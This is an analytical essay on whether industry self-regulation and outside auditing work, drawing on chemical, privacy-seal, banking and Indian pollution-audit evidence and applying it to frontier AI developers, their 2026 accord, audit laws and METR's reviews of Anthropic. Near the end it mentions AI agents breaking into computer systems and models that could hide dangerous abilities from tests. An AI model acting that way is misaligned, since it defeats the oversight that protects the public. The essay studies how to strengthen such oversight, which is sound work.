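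The nuclear power industry had the strongest shared interest, but it has never published the results of its own inspections. The arrangement depends on the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) being honest with its members and on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) acting when members ignore INPO. The industry's small size also helped, because its 26 chief executives could all meet together. A ranking would probably embarrass fewer people in an industry with thousands of firms.

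Data security lacks regular inspection most of all. The FTC usually investigates after something has gone wrong, and it generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair practice, only for breaking a later order. Breaches have become more visible since 2003, when California began requiring companies to tell people about stolen data, and other states followed. But Wyndham took two months to notice its second break-in, and did so only because customers complained. A breach at one company rarely hurts its competitors much and may even send them customers. So it is unsurprising that the evidence of real improvement is weakest here. The FTC's list of bad practices became much longer and more specific, but no good measure shows that personal data became safer as a result.

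## When have industry norms settled at the minimum?

Researchers have had better evidence of results for three other norms than for data security: the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, privacy seals on websites, and banks' use of their own risk models. All three spread widely, but researchers found that performance lagged behind adoption in each case.

### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990, 14 per cent of Americans had a favourable opinion of the chemical industry, down from 30 per cent a decade earlier. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so careless firms also hurt the reputation of careful ones. In 1989 the industry's American trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, created the Responsible Care programme and made it a condition of membership.

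Members had to adopt ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them, but each company set its own targets. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much. King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a programme to reduce office paper use could have met it. Companies graded their own progress every year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that ignored the codes but had never done so.

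King and Lenox compared members with non-members using the toxic release reports that American factories must send to the government. Their data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of the 246 chemicals they tracked, they gave more weight to those for which a smaller spill triggers an emergency report. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit in a given year, and measured how far each plant was above or below that level.

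Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members of Responsible Care, as were larger and better-known ones. After the programme began, the yearly rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with only about 2 points among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped most among companies that had not joined, by drawing public attention to them.

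Members also improved more slowly than similar companies, but this difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms. That test depends on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, so it could easily miss a real effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully. The study is therefore better evidence that the programme failed to help than that it did harm.

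### Why poor performers joined

The weakness was that membership appealed more to heavy polluters than to clean companies. A heavy polluter is more likely to face lawsuits and protests, so it gains more from looking like everyone else. After an accident, it can cite its membership as evidence that it followed accepted practice. Joining also required little of a company that did not intend to change, because nobody checked its results. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, calls this adverse selection and distinguishes it from moral hazard, in which companies make less effort once membership protects them.

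To separate the two, researchers need something that leads a company to join but does not directly affect the pollution they are measuring. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) uses the characteristics of a company's other plants. For example, local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join Responsible Care. Its Louisiana plant would then become a member too, although the New Jersey pressure gave that plant no direct reason to pollute less.

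A study of 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 estimated that membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with an equivalent plant outside it. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase would cancel almost four years of reductions.

The size of that effect is uncertain. In an earlier draft with 2,735 plants, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no significant average effect on pollution per employee, with a likely range from a 2 per cent fall to a 12 per cent rise. The draft's estimates depended heavily on the correction for selection, with members' pollution about 20 per cent higher before it and 3 to 5 per cent higher after it. Both versions of the paper suggest that the programme is unlikely to have achieved the reduction it promised.

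The best argument for the programme is that it may have prevented accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* that membership cut serious accidents by 2.99 a year for every 100 plants, or 69 per cent. They explain that safety pays for itself through lower insurance and liability costs, and that managers can improve it considerably just by being more attentive. Cutting pollution, by contrast, usually requires new equipment, and much of the pollution was legal.

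The explanation is convincing, but the 69 per cent estimate is probably too high. It implies that without the programme, members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants, almost four times the actual rate at non-members' plants. A second method, which matched similar plants, estimated a reduction of only 0.66 accidents. Even the smaller reduction would be a real benefit, and it suggests that members of a weak programme may still keep the promises that save them money.

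### What outside certification changed

By 2002, government rules covered 75 per cent of Responsible Care's original activities, up from 13 per cent in 1988, according to a draft paper by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*. The programme had once gone well beyond the legal minimum but now added little to it. The association announced a new version in 2002, and from 2005 it required every member to hire an accredited outside auditor. Members had to pass their first audits by the end of 2007 and renew their certificates every three years.

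Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found that certification had no statistically discernible effect on pollution. They followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared the change in members' emissions after 2005 with the change at other chemical plants. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, used the same approach on 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on how often accidents happened or how severe they were.

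The most likely reason is that the auditors certified only that a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals. The standard did not set a level of emissions. The programme therefore remained management-based, in Coglianese and Lazer's terms, and an honest auditor could certify a heavy polluter with good procedures.

King later took a more favourable view of the programme in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, crediting the industry with responding to the 2000 study by adding outside checks and a way to discipline members. King also cites newer research finding that members were more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. But that research came out in 2005, the year compulsory certification began, so it cannot show what certification achieved.

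The norm is still spreading. In February 2026, Canada's chemical industry association agreed to adopt the American certification model, according to Chemical Processing's *ACC, Canada’s CIAC Align Responsible Care Certifications* (2026). The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that auditors visit nearly 1,200 members' facilities and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6 per cent since 2017. These figures cover only members, so they don't show whether members did better than other companies.

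Frontier AI has far fewer firms than the chemical industry, and a bad company is harder to hide among a dozen than among 1,500. Developers without a published safety framework mostly score worse in the AI Safety Index than those with one. That comparison is partly circular, because the index gives credit for publishing a framework, but it does not suggest that the worst developers rushed to publish one. However, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in concentrated industries nearly all firms tend to adopt a programme at the same time, which leaves researchers with hardly any non-members for comparison. Nuclear power's INPO also had few members, but King and Lenox attribute its success partly to the government regulator behind it.

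### Privacy seals

In the late 1990s, online shoppers had little idea which websites would misuse their details. TRUSTe and BBBOnLine sold privacy seals that websites could display to reassure shoppers. In 1999 the FTC endorsed such schemes as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy, and well-known companies such as Microsoft and eBay displayed TRUSTe's seal.

Benjamin Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether trustworthy sites were more likely to have a seal than untrustworthy ones. (He is a different scholar from the sociologist Lauren Edelman.) A seal is useful to visitors only if this is true. To judge which sites were trustworthy, he used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software entered a new email address in every form it found and counted the messages that followed.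 It also installed the sites' programs on isolated virtual computers and scanned them for spyware. One site with a TRUSTe seal, Maxmoolah, generated 485 emails a week.

The table gives the results for about half a million of the most visited websites.

| Websites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
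| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

A well-informed visitor who saw TRUSTe's seal should therefore have trusted the site slightly less. The result held after Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and it also held among sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests.

TRUSTe's weak point was that the companies it certified paid it up to $7,999 a year each, while it earned no fee from a site it rejected. It had revoked only two certificates in ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints it received from January 2003 led it to require a change at any site. Quality also seems to have fallen as the scheme grew. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 failed the later tests, but 3.4 per cent of the 1,554 certified in January 2006 did. Edelman's comparison assumes that each site's behaviour stayed the same over the years. He suggests that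 the scheme survived because some users were slow to notice the decline and still trusted the seal because of its reputable early members.

Charging sites for a seal does not always make it unreliable. BBBOnLine charged almost as much as TRUSTe, but it also required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and to have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Its better result rests on only three untrustworthy sites and was not statistically significant, so the evidence against TRUSTe is stronger than the evidence for BBBOnLine. The stricter seal also attracted few customers. BBBOnLine had issued 631 certificates and had a backlog of applicants, and it later closed the programme to new ones.

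TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful one first had to change its policies, practices or website. This is a fair objection, because TRUSTe may have improved sites that were worse than average to begin with, and Edelman's comparison cannot rule this out. His tests also covered spam and spyware, while TRUSTe's rules mainly concerned privacy policies, and he disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. But visitors used the seal to decide which sites were safe, and for that purpose it was misleading even if TRUSTe had improved every site it certified.

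TRUSTe's claim to be rigorous became harder to believe in November 2014, when the FTC accused it of failing to carry out more than 1,000 of the yearly reviews it had promised between 2006 and January 2013. The FTC also accused it of letting customers describe it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit business in 2008. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014), TRUSTe settled without admitting wrongdoing, and its chief executive, Chris Babel, said it regretted falling short of "our own standards".

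TRUSTe paid $200,000, less than $200 for each missed review. The FTC's order, which became final in March 2015, bars the company from misrepresenting how it certifies sites and requires it to keep fuller records of its work on children's privacy. The FTC's case concerned broken promises about the reviews rather than the quality of the standards.

### Banks that measure their own risk

Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, known as capital, so that they can absorb losses without failing. Capital is expensive, so banks generally prefer to hold less of it. The first international rules, which the Basel Committee of bank supervisors agreed in 1988, required the same capital for a loan to a solid company as to a shaky one. The second version, Basel II, let large banks use their own models to estimate each borrower's chance of default. Supervisors had to approve the models,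 but the banks built them and supplied the data.

A lower estimate means less capital. Suppose a bank lends €1 million to a large company for two and a half years and would lose 45 per cent of the money after a default. The Basel formula converts the estimated yearly chance of default into a risk weight, and the bank must hold 8 per cent of the weighted loan. At a 1 per cent chance of default, the weight is about 92.3 per cent, so the bank needs

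€1,000,000 × 0.923 × 0.08 ≈ €73,900.

If the bank's model puts the chance at 0.5 per cent, the weight falls to 69.6 per cent and the capital to €55,700. The loan is as risky as before, but the bank needs a quarter less capital for it.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied individual loans in Germany and found that banks systematically underreported risk. German banks had moved to the new approach in stages, so the researchers could compare loans under the old and new rules. In a 2016 version of the study, Behn and colleagues found banks' estimated default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage point below the actual rates. The €1 million example uses the lower end of that range.

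Behn and colleagues found more underreporting at the German banks that had more to gain from it. A general failure to foresee the financial crisis would not explain that pattern, though it could have led to some honest mistakes. The new rules arrived in Germany just before the crisis, and a model built on data from good years would have predicted too few defaults. But banks also charged higher interest on loans they made under the new approach, even though their models rated those loans as safer. This suggests that the staff who set interest rates knew more about the risk than the banks reported to supervisors.

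The weak point here was that companies took their own measurements and benefited from low readings. The main argument for allowing this is that banks know their borrowers better than any supervisor does. A crude rule can also do harm. If it requires the same capital for a safe loan and a risky one, the bank has a reason to choose the risky one, which pays more interest. Behn and colleagues nevertheless favour simpler and more transparent rules, because total credit risk at the banks rose after a reform meant to make them safer.

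The Basel Committee kept the models but limited how much banks could gain from them. Under the "output floor" it agreed in December 2017, a bank's total risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5 per cent of what they would be under standard weights set by regulators. The standard weight for an unrated company is usually 100 per cent, which would mean €80,000 of capital for the €1 million loan. If all the bank's loans are like this one, the floor is €58,000 for each.

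| Bank's estimate of the yearly chance of default | Capital under the bank's model | Capital with the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | €73,900 | €73,900 |
| 0.5% | €55,700 | €58,000 |
| 0.25% | €39,600 | €58,000 |

If the true chance of default is 1 per cent, the floor corrects much of the capital shortfall from the lowest estimate, but it recovers only €2,300 of the €18,200 shortfall from a more moderate underestimate of 0.5 per cent. It also weakens the incentive to make safer loans, because a bank already at the floor cannot reduce its required capital by making them.

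Lawmakers can also weaken the floor. The European Union is phasing it in between 2025 and 2030. Until the end of 2032, banks may also use a standard weight of 65 per cent for unrated companies whose chance of default they estimate at 0.5 per cent or less, so their own estimates help set the limit that was supposed to constrain them. With that weight, the floor for the example falls to €37,700 and has no effect on the bank that estimated 0.5 per cent.

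Like banks, frontier developers measure their own risk when they test whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, and a low result can save them the cost of stronger safeguards. But Behn and colleagues could check the banks' estimates against what happened to the loans, because a borrower either repays or defaults, usually within a few years. Nobody can check a developer's estimate of a rare catastrophe this way. Regulators could not simply copy the output floor either, because there is no agreed standard calculation of AI risk to base it on.

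## Can outside auditors keep a norm from slipping?

Companies that measure their own risk have a reason to report low figures. An outside auditor can check those figures, but it can be lenient too when the companies it certifies pay it, as happened with TRUSTe's privacy seals. The best evidence on how to prevent this comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

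### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit. The auditor visits three times a year, measures the pollution in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running. An auditor could lose its certificate for a false report, and a plant that submitted no report could lose its water and electricity.

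*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) examined plants that chose their own auditors and paid them about $480 per audit on average. An honest audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about $800, so an auditor who charged the average price and took every sample would have lost about $320. Before the trial, auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200. The regulator did not trust the reports and gave them only a cursory review.

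In 2009 and 2010, the researchers and the regulator changed the system for about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose that half at random and left the rest under the old rules for comparison.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about $480 on average | A central fund, at a fixed $900 |
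| Who checked the readings | Hardly anyone | A second team, for a random 20% |
| Reward for accuracy | None | A bonus scheme in the second year |

The second team came from engineering colleges that never audited plants of this class, so its members did not compete with the auditors for work. They arrived unannounced, usually ten days after the auditor, and took the same measurements at the same places. In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched the second team's earned $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

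Towards the end of the trial, the researchers also sent second teams to plants under the old system. The legal limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and auditors there reported that 93 per cent of plants met it. They placed 73 per cent just below the limit, between three quarters of it and the limit itself. The second teams found only 19 per cent of plants in that range and 59 per cent above the limit. The auditors had apparently made up many of their figures and chosen ones that would not attract attention.

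Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut false reports by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported more pollution at the plants they were randomly assigned to, so the new system probably did not just attract more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the regulator punished plants. It issued closure warnings or cut off utilities in over 70 per cent of its actions against plants at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent of its actions against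 plants less than 50 per cent over it. A plant slightly over the limit was therefore unlikely to face a severe penalty if its auditor reported honestly.

The estimated fall in pollution is less certain than the fall in false reporting. It depends partly on a few very dirty plants, and capping the highest 1 per cent of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations. The trial also lasted only two years, and the second teams might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

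Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they cannot say for certain which ones mattered. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. Without checks, an auditor could collect a higher fee and still invent the readings. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with some checks.

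### Who audits AI developers now

AI auditing resembles the old system in Gujarat more than the new one. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how frontier developers largely control what outsiders assess, who does the testing, who pays and what becomes public. Outsiders usually need a developer to invite or hire them. Some have had very little time for their tests, and others limited access to details of the model. Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations that evaluate AI or promote its evaluation, so they have an interest in a larger role for evaluators, but their description fits the arrangements behind many system cards.

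In September 2026, after a series of break-ins by AI agents, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to place outside evaluators inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic also worked with the consulting firm Accenture to create an evaluation business. According to Kalkar and colleagues, disputes over what evaluators may publish have already cast doubt on their independence.

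### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. Each company sets up controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, including whether they break into computer systems, and an internal team verifies that the controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator then independently assesses the controls, and a committee of independent board members receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

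The accord had no dates at first, but in December the companies agreed to the following timetable (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

| What each company agreed to do | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Say how and when it will introduce technical safety controls | December 2026 |
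| Adopt minimum standards of its own for the controls | January 2027 |
| Aim to have independent directors meet and check its compliance | January 2027 |

The companies will therefore hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the minimum standards that the auditors will presumably apply. An auditor hired early could help write those standards, but it would be judging its own work. The timetable also sets no deadline for auditors to finish, and its last commitment is only to "aim" to hold a meeting.

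The companies write their own standards and have agreed to meet regularly to develop common ones. Each also hires its own auditor. Mascellino writes that the auditor's findings go to the company's board, and doesn't mention publication. A company that fails its audit faces no penalty under the accord, which creates no new legal duties. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

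Supporters see this as a strength. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the several layers of auditing and control were needed to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. If the companies keep to the accord's timetable, they will also have auditors at least a year before any American state requires them. The signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

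Basu (2026) summed up the terms less kindly in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Desai (2026) makes a more detailed criticism in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain customers if the companies adopted the qualifications and accreditation that the article recommends. The article is still correct that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. An auditor might agree to leave the main risks out of its review and then issue a favourable report, which customers could mistake for approval of the whole system.

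### Audit duties and licensed auditors

Legislators have begun to fill some of these gaps, usually one at a time. California's SB 53 doesn't require audits, but Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, does. Starting in 2028, large frontier developers must have qualified, independent auditors audit their catastrophic risk assessments every year.

Other laws and bills focus on the auditors. They would create independent verification organisations, which are government-approved expert bodies that assess whether AI systems meet set criteria. Kalkar and colleagues compare the main examples.

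| Measure | Status | Must frontier developers be assessed? | Who approves the assessors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, July 2026 | Yearly from 2028 | Law requires "qualified professionals" |
| California SB 813 | Law, September 2026 | No | A state agency |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law, May 2026 | Pilot programme | The state, which may select up to five |
| Ohio HB 628 | Bill, December 2025 | No, the scheme is voluntary | The state, through a licence |
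| FRONTIER AI Act | Federal bill, July 2026 | Every six months | The Commerce Department |

California will therefore approve assessors that no developer has to use. To be approved, an assessor must show that it is independent and has documented methods, which answers part of Desai's complaint. But a developer that expects a bad result can decline to be assessed. The firms that do get assessed may then be the ones that were already careful, the reverse of what happened with Responsible Care.

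The FRONTIER AI Act would combine the two approaches by requiring assessments and licensing the people who carry them out. A separate federal proposal, the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would give most of the licensing to CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. Licensing would then depend heavily on a body that had no permanent leader in late 2026.

Federal legislation could also remove the Illinois duty before it takes effect. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (October 2026), Mowshowitz discussed a leaked Anthropic draft bill, a variant of the FRONTIER AI Act. Mowshowitz considered the draft stronger in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

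None of this settles what a developer must do to pass. Many of the bills acknowledge that there are no agreed standards for AI systems or for the organisations that assess them, and refer to existing guidance from governments, standards bodies and academics. Connecticut comes closest, because the assessors it chooses will use risk standards set by the state.

Kalkar and colleagues argue that an audit finding should cover only the version and uses that the assessor examined, and should lapse when the developer changes the model substantially. Frontier developers release new models every few months, so several could come out between yearly audits. An auditor could instead examine how the company tests every model, but the audit would then rely more on paperwork and less on direct examination of the models.

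The laws and bills also do less about auditors' financial incentives than the Gujarat trial did. Licensing can exclude incompetent auditors, but a licensed auditor still has a reason to please a client that can replace it. Random assignment would be harder in AI, since few organisations have the necessary skills and each would need time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that in complex settings a regulator could assign auditors for longer than a year. Paying auditors from a common fund seems easier to copy, and Kalkar and colleagues also want to separate the organisation that pays from the one that evaluates.

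### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much an outsider can learn without a licence or legal powers. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic based its argument that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low on four claims. It said that its models were unlikely to be good at acting harmfully without being noticed, and that the misalignment it knew about was unlikely to do much harm. It also said that its models were very unlikely to have severe misalignment that it had missed, and that its monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage from most kinds of misalignment.

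Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined that argument for METR in October. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to the safeguards or to alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

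This agreement is much less reassuring than it first appears, because if the risk is low mainly due to limited ability, that reason weakens with each stronger model, even if Anthropic keeps every safeguard in place. Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They could check the company's reasoning, but they could not establish from a written report that its tests had caught every dangerous tendency.

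Reading the internal version changed the outside reviewers' view in one respect. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version could not have discovered this, which is a good argument for letting outsiders see confidential material.

METR published a second review in November, this time of the section on AI that automates research and development. It had better access and more freedom to report.

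| | October review | November review |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Misaligned models | AI that automates research |
| Evidence | Anthropic's internal report | The private report and extensive other internal data |
| Anthropic's control | Could veto publication or redact anything | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had |
| Level of risk | Low | Low |
| Main reservation | The evidence could not rule out misalignment | The models may already have crossed a warning threshold |

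In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. A reviewer who only confirmed that Anthropic had followed its procedure would have had no reason to raise that possibility.

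The change in publication rights also matters. Anthropic made no redactions to the October review, and METR changed none of its conclusions at the company's request, but a company with a veto could suppress a different review without anyone outside knowing. Suppose a company commissions ten reviews, half of them favourable, and vetoes three of the unfavourable ones. The public sees seven reviews, of which 71 per cent are favourable. Together these would mislead the public even if each were honest, as New York's bias audits may when employers post only the good ones.

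METR's access has since widened further. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk assessors, along with company computers and office space, according to Akinai (2026) in the Japanese outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun. Anthropic has no veto over the METR staff's published risk analysis.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that this kind of access is still no real check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if its staff who deal with Anthropic had to meet accountants' independence rules. METR is also small, and Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors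 who work inside some banks, but banks can't dismiss their supervisors.

The case that METR lacks power is stronger than the case that it lacks honesty. METR has repeatedly published conclusions that Anthropic would not have chosen. Anthropic's February report put the risk from automated research at very low, and METR's earlier *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. But METR could not require Anthropic to collect better evidence or delay a model, whereas the regulator in Gujarat could close the plant. METR's findings had an effect only if Anthropic, its customers or a regulator chose to act on them.

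An outside body can examine several companies in the same way. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risk from AI agents that developers use internally. If such studies became routine, a developer that fell behind the others would find it harder to blame the limits of the science. But participation was voluntary, so the company with the most to hide could decline.

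### Could insurers apply pressure?

Insurers have a direct reason to inspect carefully, because they lose money when they miss a danger. Hartford's engineers inspected boilers, and the nuclear utilities' own insurer uses INPO's ratings to set premiums. An AI insurer could likewise charge more, or refuse cover, when a developer's safeguards are weak.

This would probably work better for frequent, moderate losses than for catastrophes. Insurers set prices from past claims, and there are few records of severe harm from frontier models. Policies also cap payouts. If an insurer covers up to $500 million and a model does $10 billion in damage, the insurer bears only 5 per cent of the loss and has little reason to care about the rest. Counting on insurers for the largest risks would be unwise until there is evidence that they have changed what frontier developers do.

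### Auditing against undefined criteria

The Gujarat auditors had a great advantage over anyone who audits a frontier developer, because the law set a numerical limit for each pollutant and a second team could measure the same chimney to check whether the first had reported truthfully. An AI auditor can establish more the closer a developer's commitment comes to a numerical limit that a second auditor can check.

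| Commitment | What an auditor could establish |
|---|---|
| A central system halts a job's output within 35 seconds | Whether it does, by timing it |
| Staff test each new model for help with biological weapons | Whether they ran the tests and reported the results accurately |
| Safeguards are "adequate" | Whether the company followed its own process, and whether the auditor finds its reasons convincing |

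Commitments like the first two suit the methods that worked in Gujarat. In one respect AI is easier to check than a factory, because a second team can run the same test on an exact copy of the model, whereas a chimney's emissions may have changed by the time anyone returns. Suppose a developer misreports ten test results and a second team repeats each test with a probability of 20 per cent. The chance that it repeats at least one of the ten is

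1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89 per cent.

If the developer misreports only one result, the chance of catching it is 20 per cent. So random checks discourage widespread dishonesty well but are less good at finding one crucial lie, unless the second team always repeats the tests that matter most. Repeating a test also can't reveal that it was badly designed. If a model can hide a dangerous ability from the test, both teams will get the same reassuring result.

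With a commitment like the third, the easiest and safest thing for an auditor to certify is that the company followed its own procedure. Responsible Care's auditors did much the same when they certified management systems, and this had no detectable effect on pollution. METR's reviews show that a capable outsider can go further and judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion. But that judgement is an expert opinion, and a developer that dislikes it can look for another expert. A regulator could limit this by choosing the reviewer and requiring the company to publish the result.

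Audits may also encourage companies to promise less. A developer that expects an auditor to check every number in its framework has a reason to remove the numbers, just as SB 53 gives developers a reason to use vague wording. And an auditor who applies the company's own text will not object when the text changes. When Anthropic extended its testing interval from three months to six, a developer that tested every five months would have gone from failing to passing without doing anything differently. To catch this, an auditor would have to compare each new framework with the old one and report what had weakened, or apply a standard that the company cannot rewrite.
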